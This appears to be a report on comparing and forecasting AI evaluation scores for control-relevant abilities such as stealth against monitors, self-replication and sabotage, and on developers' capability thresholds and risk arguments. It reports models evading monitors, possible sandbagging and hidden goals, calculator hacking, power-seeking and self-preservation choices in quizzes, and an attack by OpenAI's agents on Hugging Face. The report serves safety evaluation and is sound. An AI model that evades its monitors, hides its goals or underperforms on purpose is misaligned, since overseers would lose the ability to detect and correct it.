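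Two companies' scores sometimes can't be compared even when they come from the same test. Anthropic and OpenAI both measure models' control over their visible reasoning with the method that Chen, McCarthy and colleagues introduced. Anthropic found that control peaked with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and then declined, with Opus 4.8 among the lowest. OpenAI found a sharp rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. The trends may really differ, but Anthropic ordered its models by release at maximum reasoning effort, while OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length. Models have less control over longer chains, so the decline Anthropic found could partly come from newer models reasoning for longer. Anthropic also plots control against length, which helps account for this effect, but that chart doesn't put Claude and GPT models on one scale.

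Harnesses also differ between companies. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, R&D World lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% and Opus 4.8 at 82.7%. The GPT-5.5 figure comes from OpenAI's launch materials and was obtained using Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool. The developers' choice of tool could easily account for the 0.7-point gap.

Outside evaluators can make scores more comparable by running every company's models in one harness, as Palisade did for replication and METR does for time horizons. Their access may still differ between models. For Sol, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version as well as the final one. If another company offered only its public product, a gap between the two models' scores could partly reflect the access each company gave METR.

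### Rerunning old models

The most direct way to make the scores comparable is to run the older model again under the new conditions. In the monitor example, the developer would test the older model against the new monitor. If it escaped detection in 5% of the tasks it completed, its rate would be 2%, and the newer model's 6% would correctly appear as a rise.

Anthropic often retests older models when it changes a test. After it repaired the LinuxBench software, it measured every model in the comparison again. It did the same after changing a test in which an investigating model tries to extract a secret password. With Opus 4.6 as the investigator, Opus 4.6 had protected the password best. With Mythos Preview as the investigator and three times as many investigations, Opus 4.6 tied for first with Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. Without the reruns, nobody could have separated the new model's performance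 from the effect of the new investigator.

Rerunning old models costs money, and a harness built for new models may not suit them. Outsiders cannot rerun a model once its developer retires it from public use. The developer might keep the weights but would still have to maintain the software that runs them.

If only the monitor has changed between two system cards, the new monitor can score saved transcripts of the old model's runs. This would give a fair estimate of how often the new monitor would have caught the behaviour in those runs. It wouldn't show how the old model would have behaved if it had been told about the new monitor, and it can't make the scores comparable if the tasks or the agent's instructions have changed.

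A developer can also test the new model against both monitors. In the example, the new model's 24% against the old monitor could then be compared with the old model's published 12%, even if the old model no longer existed. This works only while the old monitor is available, and the monitor is also a model that will eventually be retired.

### Shared anchor tasks

Test designers often have to replace tasks because models solve them all or the answers leak. They can still compare models across versions by keeping some tasks, called anchors, unchanged and using only the scores on those.

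For example, an old model might score 45% on the first version of a test and a new model 40% on a harder second version. If both versions contain the same 20 anchor tasks, and the old model solved 8 of them and the new model 12, the new model did 20 percentage points better on the anchors despite its lower total score.

Twenty anchors give only a rough estimate, however. If the two results are independent, the 95% interval around that gain runs from about −10 to +50 points. With 170 anchors, it would run from about +10 to +30. In its card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic compared models on the roughly 170 LinuxBench tasks that all of them had attempted. That many tasks is enough to detect a large difference in how often models complete a task, but it is less helpful for stealth success rates of a few per cent, because the difference between 2% and 5% on 170 tasks is about five successes.

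The main advantage of anchors is that they work even when the old model is no longer available, as long as somebody saved its result on each task. A published average is not enough, because it doesn't show which tasks the model solved. The other conditions must also stay the same. For example, if the monitor has changed, a covert task is no longer an anchor, even if its wording is identical.

Anchor tasks also stop measuring progress once every new model solves them. METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger set as nearly saturated. Keeping anchor tasks secret reduces the risk that developers train on them, but it stops outsiders from checking them.

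### Item response theory

Item response theory, a method that designers of school examinations use to compare pupils who sat different papers, makes fuller use of overlapping results. It estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task together. A common version is:

P(model *i* succeeds on task *j*) = σ(*a*ⱼ × (θᵢ − *b*ⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, *b*ⱼ is the task's difficulty, and *a*ⱼ is how sharply the task separates weak models from strong ones. METR's formula has the same form, but METR bases a task's difficulty on the time people need to complete it and gives each model its own slope. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same general idea to combine benchmarks.

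Suppose an old model attempted only task A and a new model attempted only task B, and each succeeded half the time. A third model attempted both tasks, and succeeded on A 73% of the time and on B 27% of the time. If *a* is 1 for both tasks, B must be 2 units harder than A, so the new model's ability is 2 units higher than the old model's even though their scores are the same. The formula predicts that the old model would have succeeded on B about 12% of the time.

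For covert action, researchers could treat each pairing of a task with a monitor as a separate item. A new monitor would then add harder items, and researchers could use any model tested against both monitors to connect the old results to the new ones.

The method assumes that a single number describes a model's ability, which is doubtful for stealth. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview had nearly the same rate when the monitor could not read their reasoning, but Mythos 5's rate fell to near zero when the monitor could. One ability score per model cannot fit both results well. Researchers could add a second ability, such as keeping the side task out of visible reasoning, but they would need many more models and tasks to estimate it.

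Thin data are a problem even when only one ability is estimated for each model. A model that fails every item, as Sonnet 5 did on LinuxArena, has no finite ability estimate unless the researcher adds an assumption about plausible values. In the discussion of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which concerns alternative fits to that data, one contributor warns that one data point per task would leave the results "very prior-driven", meaning such assumptions would largely determine them. METR found that a simpler version of its own formula, with one slope for all models, best predicted held-out results.

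Retired models can stay in the calculation as long as their results on each task are kept, but they can't attempt new tasks. If each model shares tasks only with the one before it, the comparison between the oldest and the newest depends on every link in between. With an independent standard error of 0.2 units per link, the standard error after nine links would be 0.6 units. A developer can shorten the chain by running a model on the newest tasks and monitors just before retiring it, and by saving the result of every attempt.

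## Slopes, plateaus and jumps: what the shape of a series can show

Even when evaluators test every model the same way, the shape of a series can mislead. Scores can jump suddenly or stay flat while models' abilities are improving steadily. Predicting the next model's score from a series therefore requires working out what produced its shape.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

An agent completes some tasks only if it gets every step right. If each step of such a task has the same chance *r* of going well, the chance of completing a 50-step task is *r*⁵⁰. The table applies this to four imaginary models, each more reliable than the last.

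| Reliability per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 50-step task | Average steps completed before the first mistake, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 9 |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 18 |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 31 |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 39 |

On the 50-step task, the third model looks like a breakthrough, although its reliability rose by only 3 points, compared with 5 for the second model. On the 10-step task, the same four models improve at a slowing pace. The last column gives the earliest warning: the second model got twice as far as the first while both were still failing the 50-step task nearly every time. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so their numbers would differ, but a test that requires many steps without failure will tend to show progress late and suddenly.

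Any series of scores with a fixed minimum and maximum also bends near both limits. If ability rises by the same amount with each model release, and the success rate follows the S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons, the scores might run 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%, even though progress never sped up or slowed down.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about this effect in 2022 and 2023, when most progress came from making models larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) drew attention to abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews the dispute, describes the typical pattern, in which models do no better than chance until they reach a certain scale and then do much better. If dangerous abilities arrived this way, tests on weaker models would give no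 warning of them.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of metric might create the appearance of jumps. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, they showed that scores such as exact match, which give no credit for a nearly correct answer, jump sharply, while the probability a model assigns to the correct words improves smoothly. A long answer scored by exact match is like the 50-step task, because one wrong word makes the whole answer count as wrong.

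Wei and colleagues had already tested part of this explanation. On three tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, they also used metrics that give partial credit, and the jump appeared on all of them. They concluded that exact-match scoring did not fully explain emergence.

Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, objected that some of the smooth metrics don't measure mastery of the task. One is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. On four-option questions where each option is equally likely to be correct, a model that always gives the first option 70% and the others 10% each averages 1.02, while one that always gives every option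 25% scores 0.75. Neither model's probabilities depend on the question, so the Brier score can improve smoothly before the ability improves at all.

Later work did not settle the matter. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that Du and colleagues found that abilities appear once a model's pre-training loss (its average error in predicting text) falls to a certain level, and that this threshold remains under continuous metrics. It also reports a 2024 study by Lu and colleagues, who attributed apparent emergence to models' memory, knowledge of language and ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) leaves open whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail metric but rises smoothly on a finer one.

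A jump in a pass-or-fail score can matter for loss-of-control risk even if every underlying skill improved smoothly. If a harm requires the whole task, that score is the better measure of danger. A finer score is still useful because it may rise earlier. The work of Schaeffer and his co-authors gives evaluators a reason to look for one, though Du and colleagues' results suggest checking that it tracks the ability they care about.

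### Six explanations for a plateau

A series can stop rising because the ability has stopped growing or because the test no longer shows its growth. The table lists six explanations, with an observation that would support each one over the others.

| Explanation | Observation that would single it out |
|---|---|
| Real limit | The score stays flat with better scaffolds, fine-tuning and a helpful-only version, on a test with room to rise, while general ability keeps growing. |
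| Test ceiling | The models score about the same on the current tasks but differ on harder ones. |
| Safety training | A helpful-only version continues the old trend, while the released version refuses more often. |
| Growing concealment | Among attempts without a refusal, models do worse when the instructions call a task a test of dangerous ability than when they call it routine work, and the gap widens with each release. |
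| Weak elicitation | A better scaffold or a larger computing budget raises the score, and does the same on similar harmless tasks. |
| No stronger model tested | No model in the flat stretch has more general ability than the earlier ones, and the score rises when evaluators add one that does. |

The clearest documented examples are of test ceilings. Anthropic used to give its models a set of automated AI research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could not speed up AI development much. Claude Opus 5 passed the top human thresholds on all but two of the tasks, so Anthropic no longer relies on the tasks to rule anything out. On the easier version of a model-training task, Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were almost level, with speedups of about 69-fold and 70-fold. Opus 5 had a clear lead on the harder version, which starts from code that is already efficient. The results from the easier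 version alone would have suggested that progress had stopped.

Weak elicitation can have an even larger effect. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple scaffold, and it scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench. The same model scored 62% with the best public scaffold. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that it often cannot fine-tune the models it tests, does not give them all the computing power they could use, and does not always build a scaffold to suit the task. Any of these limits could cause a plateau in its series.

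The easiest checks, which need no new runs, are to look up whether the models in the flat stretch were more capable in general than their predecessors and to count the tasks that no model has solved. Testing for safety training or concealment is harder, because the developer may be the only one with a helpful-only version or the ability to fine-tune the model. A real limit is the hardest explanation to establish, since evaluators have to exclude the other five. Even then, the limit applies only to the kinds of model tested so far, and a new training method might remove it.

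SHADE-Arena scores levelled off after Claude Mythos Preview, and published data can rule out only some of the possible causes. The test's ceiling is not the cause, because stealth success rates were below 20%. Nor is the lack of a stronger model, because later models were at least as capable in general. Weak elicitation partly explains the plateau, since better instructions raised Mythos 5's rate. Safety training may also contribute. The published results don't establish that the models reached a real limit in ability.

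### What a score of zero rules out

Many control-relevant scores are at or near zero, where a series looks flat for another reason. If an agent's true success rate is *p* and its attempts are independent, its chance of failing all *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If all 100 attempts fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 3%, so an evaluator can rule out a rate of 10% with confidence, but not one of 2%.

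However, attempts at the same task are seldom independent. Suppose an evaluator spreads 100 attempts over 24 tasks, and the agent either always or never succeeds at a given task. Repeating a task then adds no information, so the evaluator has only 24 independent results, and the upper bound for tasks of that kind is about 12%. Even 10,000 attempts at the same 24 tasks would leave the bound at about 12%. If attempts at the same task had a correlation of 0.5, the 100 attempts would give about as much information as 39 independent ones, and the bound would be about 7%.

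Because stealth successes cluster in a few of SHADE-Arena's 24 tasks, the bound for a model that never succeeded there would be closer to 12% than to 3%. The calculation also treats the tasks as a random sample of the situations that matter. Test designers choose tasks for other reasons, such as how easily software can score them, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Published error bars can hide this uncertainty. The UK AI Security Institute calculates its standard errors from the spread of success rates across tasks, which is a sensible way to handle repeated attempts. But when every task has a success rate of zero, there is no spread, so the error bar has no length. Anthropic's bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the results, have the same problem, because resampling zeros produces only zeros. A zero without an error bar can look like the most certain point on a chart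 even though the true rate could be several per cent.

A floor can also hide rapid growth. If one model succeeds in 0.1% of attempts and its successor in 1%, and each makes 100 independent attempts, there is about a 33% chance that both will score zero. Similarly, at the ceiling, a model that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 0.1% of the time can both score 100%. Evaluators can avoid both problems by including tasks of varied difficulty, so that some scores fall in the middle of the range.

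### Lines that can never fall

The UK AI Security Institute's best-so-far line shows the highest score to date, so it can only rise or stay level. This suits some purposes, such as a government estimating what the most capable available model could do, because the release of a weaker model is no reason to lower that estimate.

The best-so-far line is much less useful for judging whether the ability is still growing. When it is flat, newer models might be matching the record or falling far below it. For stealth, the line would have stayed level when Mythos 5 scored near zero, so a reader would not have seen the drop.

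A lucky result also stays in the line permanently, inflating it just as reporting the best of several snapshots would. If evaluators tested 20 equally able models and the random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the line would on average be about 3.5 points too high after five models and 5.6 after all 20. It would therefore climb without any progress, and faster in periods when evaluators tested more models. Plotting every model's score beside the line would show both problems.

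The institute plots models on the chart by their original release date, but for some models released before 2025 it tested a later version. It acknowledges that if the later versions were better, the early scores are too high for their dates, and the real pace of improvement was faster than the chart suggests.

### When extrapolation is justified

Extending a trend to the next model is reasonable when the series covers enough model generations, the test harness has stayed the same, scores are not close to the metric's maximum, and earlier forecasts made in the same way have been accurate.

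The precision of a forecast depends heavily on the number of model generations tested. Suppose scores typically lie about 2 points from a straight line fitted through them. With three models, the 95% interval for the fourth model's score extends 46 points in each direction, which makes the forecast useless. With eight models, the interval for the ninth extends about 6 points in each direction. Few series relevant to control include eight models tested under the same conditions.

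A straight line through scores of 73% and 88% would put the next model at 103%, above the maximum possible score. An S-shaped curve avoids this problem, and so does a measure with no maximum, such as the time horizon. Even then, a test can lack tasks long enough to measure the newest models, as METR found at 16 hours.

Confirming a change in slope takes more than one model. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were on the older trend line, and Opus 5 was the first Opus model above it. Anthropic did not take this as an acceleration beyond the one it had seen with Mythos Preview, but said the picture was "not conclusive". That caution makes sense for a single score with a 95% interval more than nine points wide.

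### How well past forecasts have done

Pimpale and colleagues tested six ways of forecasting benchmark scores. They divided 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the earlier groups and used it to predict the scores of the best models in the next group. The most accurate method predicted a measure of general ability from the release date, then used that to predict the benchmark score. Its typical error (root mean square) was 8.2 percentage points. A similar method that used Elo ratings, which come from people's choices between two models' answers, had an error of 9.5 points. Predicting scores directly from the release date had an error of 12.5 points, and the worst method had an error of 19.7.

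These errors are small enough for the forecasts to be useful, but the researchers had so little data that some test periods lasted only two months. The tests therefore provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year or more ahead. The benchmarks also consisted of questions rather than long agent tasks.

The team then used Elo ratings to forecast agents' scores for January 2026. They predicted 54% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best available one. The 33-point gap is more than three times the method's typical error, so a wrong assumption about elicitation could throw a forecast off by far more than that error. For Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, the forecasts were 55% with a simple scaffold and 66% with the best one.

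Longer-range forecasts were much less certain. On RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match the human expert baseline around December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. They also warned that progress might be faster than they forecast, because they had fitted their forecasts almost entirely to models that improved through pre-training, and developers were just starting to train models to reason at length.

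A model's individual abilities are harder to forecast than its average performance. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 study by David Owen, who could predict models' overall performance on BIG-Bench from the computing power used to train them, but not their performance on single tasks. A test of covert action is more like a single task than an average over many, so a method that forecasts general ability well may still not forecast stealth well.

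Forecasting rare behaviour poses a different problem, because the behaviour may not appear at all in a test of normal size. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated from a small number of prompts to a much larger number for the same model. They measured each prompt's probability of producing the behaviour, even when it was tiny, and studied the prompts with the highest probabilities. They found that if *p* is the highest probability among *n* prompts, −log *p* tends to shrink by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. For example, if the highest probability is 0.1% among 100 prompts and 1% among 1,000, −log *p* has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the highest probability will be 4.6% among 10,000 prompts and about 13% among 100,000.

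Jones and colleagues applied this to multiple-choice questions that offered Claude 3.5 Sonnet a chance to seek power, preserve itself or move its weights elsewhere. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that set up a model for a particular use. The team tested 100 to 1,000 system prompts and used the results to predict the highest probability of a misaligned choice among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 5 percentage points, or 14 points in the harder cases where no tested prompt had made the model favour the misaligned answer. Forecasts of how many system prompts would make it favour that answer were typically wrong by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for a simpler statistical method.

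The method can reveal a risk that a test with zero failures would miss, but it assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones. Choosing a misaligned answer in a quiz may also differ from taking the misaligned action. Because the method extrapolates from one model's results, it does not predict how that model's successor will behave.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used users' conversations with an existing OpenAI model to forecast how often a new one would misbehave. They had the new model write the next reply in each conversation and counted how often it misbehaved. Over three releases, the predicted and actual rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Of the 13 large changes that OpenAI's older tests also covered, the simulation predicted the direction of 12 correctly,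 and the older tests 7.

Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. They predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking, a form of cheating, per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, including tools that behaved differently. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Even forecasts that start from real conversations therefore depend heavily on how closely the simulated environment matches the real one.

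The simulation did not clearly beat a simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Many rates had hardly changed, so that forecast was often nearly right. Where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 cases. OpenAI also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations two to three years older than the use being predicted. The forecasts were still informative, but they were worst where people's use of AI had changed most, especially for misbehaviour in technical and agentic work, which matters most for loss of control.

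None of these studies forecast a future model's stealth or replication score. Zhou and Freeman's prediction about small replicators is one of the few public forecasts that could start a track record.

### What each shape supports about the next model

A steady rise across many models in one harness supports a forecast that the next model will score higher by a similar amount. Pimpale and colleagues' results suggest a typical error of 8 to 10 points over short periods, so a forecast for the next release deserves much more confidence than one for several releases ahead. The forecast also depends on scores having room to rise. Claude Opus 4.6 already completed Palisade's replication test in 81% of runs, so further progress would show up mainly on better-defended targets.

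After a jump, the next gain on the same test will often be smaller because the score is closer to its ceiling, but scores on longer versions of the task may be about to jump. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes 61% of 50-step tasks and only 13% of 200-step tasks. At 99.5% reliability, it completes 78% and 37%. Developers who see a jump should test longer versions of the task before the next release.

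A plateau supports a forecast of no change only to the extent that evaluators have ruled out other explanations for it. Williams and colleagues found that predicting the next model will match the last one is often accurate. But that prediction fails whenever something changes, which is when a developer most needs a warning. If weak elicitation or safety training might explain the plateau, the forecast should allow for a sudden rise after someone improves the scaffold or removes the training.

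A series of zeros supports a forecast of another zero only if partial progress is also flat. In the 50-step example, the first model would have about a 60% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, and the second would succeed 8% of the time. The first model would already have completed 9 steps on average, and evaluators who had recorded this average for earlier models could have seen whether it was rising. If it was, they had reason to expect the next model to score above zero.

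## What crossing a capability threshold shows

A forecast of the next model's score matters most when the score is close to a capability threshold. Below the threshold, a developer can argue that the model is safe because it lacks a capability needed to cause the harm. Crossing the threshold removes that argument, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

### The inability argument

Phuong and colleagues apply the argument to scheming. They hold that a model which fails their tests of stealth and situational awareness is "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming in real use. In general form, the argument runs:

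1. Causing the harm requires a certain ability, such as hiding a plan from a monitor.
2. If the model had the ability, the test would reveal it.
3. The model fails the test.
4. Therefore, the model cannot cause the harm.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true, so each known weakness of the argument is a way one of those premises could be false.

| Premise | What could make it false | Example |
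|---|---|---|
| The harm requires the ability. | There is another route to the harm. | An agent that can't pass a bank's identity check might break into a computer instead of renting one. |
| The test would reveal the ability. | The model sandbags, or elicitation is weak. | A new scaffold more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's result on a code-speed task. |
| The model fails the test. | The testers made too few independent attempts to tell a low success rate from zero. | A model that never succeeds on 24 tasks could still have a true success rate of about 12%. |

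Small doubts about each premise add up. If a developer is 95% sure of each of the three premises, and the doubts are independent, it can be only about 86% sure that all three are true. The conclusion also covers only the model and set-up that the developer tested, so the developer has to make the argument again if it later gives the model better tools or wider access.

### Why passing and failing are not equally informative

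Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models could cause a certain harm. All 200 have an ability that the harm requires, but so do 400 of the other 800. Models with the ability pass a test for it 95% of the time, and models without it never pass.

Of the 430 models that fail, only 10 could cause the harm. A failure therefore lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 2%. Of the 570 that pass, 190 could cause the harm, so a pass raises the chance only to 33%. Most of the models that pass have the ability but lack something else that the harm requires.

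How much a failure should reassure us depends on how reliably the test reveals the ability. If it revealed the ability only half the time, a failure would lower the chance that a model is dangerous only to 14%. A pass is more informative when few harmless models have the ability. If only 40 of the 800 harmless models had it, a pass on the original test would raise the chance of danger to 83%. Completing a whole replication attempt is therefore more alarming than renting a server, which many harmless models can do.

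### The current rules

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. A system reaches the threshold when people rely on it heavily and it has both extensive access to sensitive assets and "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Because the definition includes reliance and access, a model could cross the threshold without any change in its abilities.

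Past that threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. The argument may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to add monitoring, access restrictions, and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive or sabotage. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these industry-wide recommendations alone. For its own models, it plans to publish reports describing their abilities and propensities, its monitoring, and the overall risk.

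Anthropic has a separate threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company also counts it as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. This second test is hard to apply even though it is numerical, because METR's estimate of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's models is too uncertain to show whether the pace has doubled, let alone why.

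Google's rules for misalignment have become firmer. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced an approach based on instrumental reasoning, meaning the ability to work out how to undermine human control. In version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google still described its instrumental reasoning levels as illustrative and gave no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Version 3.1, from April 2026, has a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness, which does affect deployment decisions. Google uses tracked levels for significant risks that may appear before a model reaches a "critical" level, where the potential harm is severe.

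If a model reaches none of these levels, Google accepts the risk because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute much to serious harm, which is the inability argument. If a model reaches the tracked level for misalignment, Google must judge the security around the weights adequate. For external deployment and high-risk internal deployment, but not for further development, Google must also judge either that its safeguards reduce the risk enough or that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities needed for harm.

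OpenAI has spread its rules over several documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability. According to Fortune (2025), the framework covers dangers including models improving themselves and escaping human control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet specific regulations, adds risk tiers for loss of control. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of the *Preparedness Framework*.

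In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. The review takes place at every stage, whether or not a test has already detected a dangerous ability.

| Developer | What it assesses | Where the line lies | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Autonomy, subterfuge, reliance and access | Where catastrophic sabotage becomes plausible | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage (recommended for the industry) |
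| Google | Stealth and situational awareness | A tracked level, below the critical levels | An assessment of safeguards or propensities before deployment, and of security |
| OpenAI | Tracked capabilities, alignment and monitorability | Capability thresholds, plus risk tiers for loss of control | Stronger safeguards, in addition to the reviews at each stage |

Under each of the three rules, crossing the threshold changes the evidence a developer needs to keep using a model. The developer does not have to conclude that the model is dangerous.

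### How Anthropic's argument changed

Anthropic's sabotage risk reports show how a safety argument changes as it becomes harder to establish that a model lacks dangerous abilities. In its 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic sabotage very low but not completely negligible. It based this judgment on the model's limited abilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and the company's monitoring and security. It warned that weakening any of these could substantially increase the risk.

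One of the report's main claims was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to. Anthropic cited the model's low scores on sabotage tests and its general unreliability, which meant that complicated sabotage would probably fail visibly often enough for staff to notice. This reasoning works best for long plans. Anthropic acknowledged that it was less sure about harm from a single action, and least able to rule out the model deliberately leaking company secrets.

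METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was very low but only "mostly" agreed with the claim about hiding reasoning. METR wanted Anthropic to specify which tasks counted as complex, for instance by their length. It also argued that a model might decide to conceal a goal without writing anything down. Opus 4 could then hide a simple motive even if it was bad at hiding long chains of reasoning, so the harm might not require the tested ability. METR thought such hidden reasoning was unlikely in Opus 4.

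METR also disputed Anthropic's view that a model would have few strategic reasons to pretend to be less capable. A misaligned model might do so to mislead researchers about long-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity.

By February 2026, it had become harder to argue that models lacked the capabilities described by a threshold. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's automated tests of autonomy. It still judged the model to be below the research threshold then in force, mainly because none of the 16 employees it surveyed believed that better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic called the case for this judgement "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected models to cross the threshold in the near future.

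Anthropic had already decided to write a sabotage report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on subjective judgements about whether a model had crossed the threshold. The Opus 4.6 report also gave more weight to the model's propensities. Anthropic argued that its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that its tests had found none, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals.

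Part of the evidence on hiding was the 18% stealth success rate on SHADE-Arena. Anthropic reasoned that a model with that level of skill and a real hidden goal would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught". That is plausible if the goal requires many covert actions. If each action had an independent 18% chance of success, three would all succeed about 0.6% of the time. But a goal that required only one covert action would still have an 18% chance of success. Anthropic acknowledged that the test lacked a human baseline or any other basis for a clear threshold.

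METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* again agreed with the overall conclusion, but METR was "uncertain" whether Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals. METR worried that the alignment evidence was weaker because the model was aware it was being tested. It also learned from Anthropic that the SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that the true rate was probably lower than 18%. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth and slightly more worried about undetected errors in other experiments.

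METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on the model's autonomy. Five of the 16 employees first said that a replacement researcher was likely within three months or already possible, and changed their answers only after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, and that it was still feasible to test for an upper limit. It also said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use with no major incidents. A developer does not have that evidence when deciding whether to release a model.

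METR's agreement is useful outside support because METR saw unpublished material, but its independence was limited because Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the second review. METR reports that Anthropic's publication check changed only the wording of one minor point.

For Claude Opus 4, a low score on the covert-action tests mainly supported the claim that the model could not carry out complex sabotage undetected. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also treated a low score as a reason to trust its tests of how the model tended to behave. It wrote that too high a score would undermine trust in this behavioural evidence.

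A rise in covert-action scores is serious because it can weaken two arguments for a model's safety at once. Suppose a developer argues that a model is safe because it can't hide sabotage and because testers have seen no sign that it would try. A high covert-action score weakens the first argument. It also weakens the second, because a model that is good at hiding sabotage could have misbehaved without the testers noticing. The developer would then need evidence that doesn't depend on catching the model, such as tests showing that access controls would stop sabotage even if nobody detected it.

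### Should thresholds be fixed?

Setting a threshold in advance makes it harder for a developer to excuse a worrying result. Once a developer has built a model and planned its release, it has a financial reason to find the risk acceptable. With a clear threshold, staff also know when to begin work on safeguards, and outsiders have something to check.

There is some evidence that thresholds change what companies do. OpenAI says that it strengthened safeguards and expanded testing in June 2025 as its models approached its "High" threshold for biology. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives two reasons for strengthening the company's monitoring and containment. One was early evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The other was the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company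 Hugging Face, so the changes can't be attributed to the threshold alone. Both thresholds also concern abilities that are easier to define than evading control.

Critics object that many thresholds are arbitrary or vague. For example, a model that achieves a 299-fold speedup on Anthropic's code task is no safer than one that achieves a 301-fold speedup. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and finds it unclear how much assurance the company's safeguards must provide. An arbitrary threshold can still be a good trigger for a review, but this defence fails if the developer treats every model just below the threshold as safe.

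Precise capability thresholds also have problems. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (December 2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders had proposed shared, adjustable capability limits, with companies proving that they had adequate safeguards before exceeding each one. OpenAI favours basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at evading control without getting closer to the limit.

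A more serious objection is that a developer may discover an ability only after staff have used the model for months, or after someone builds a better scaffold. Lower warning levels and reviews before internal use help, but neither is enough if the test can't reveal the ability.

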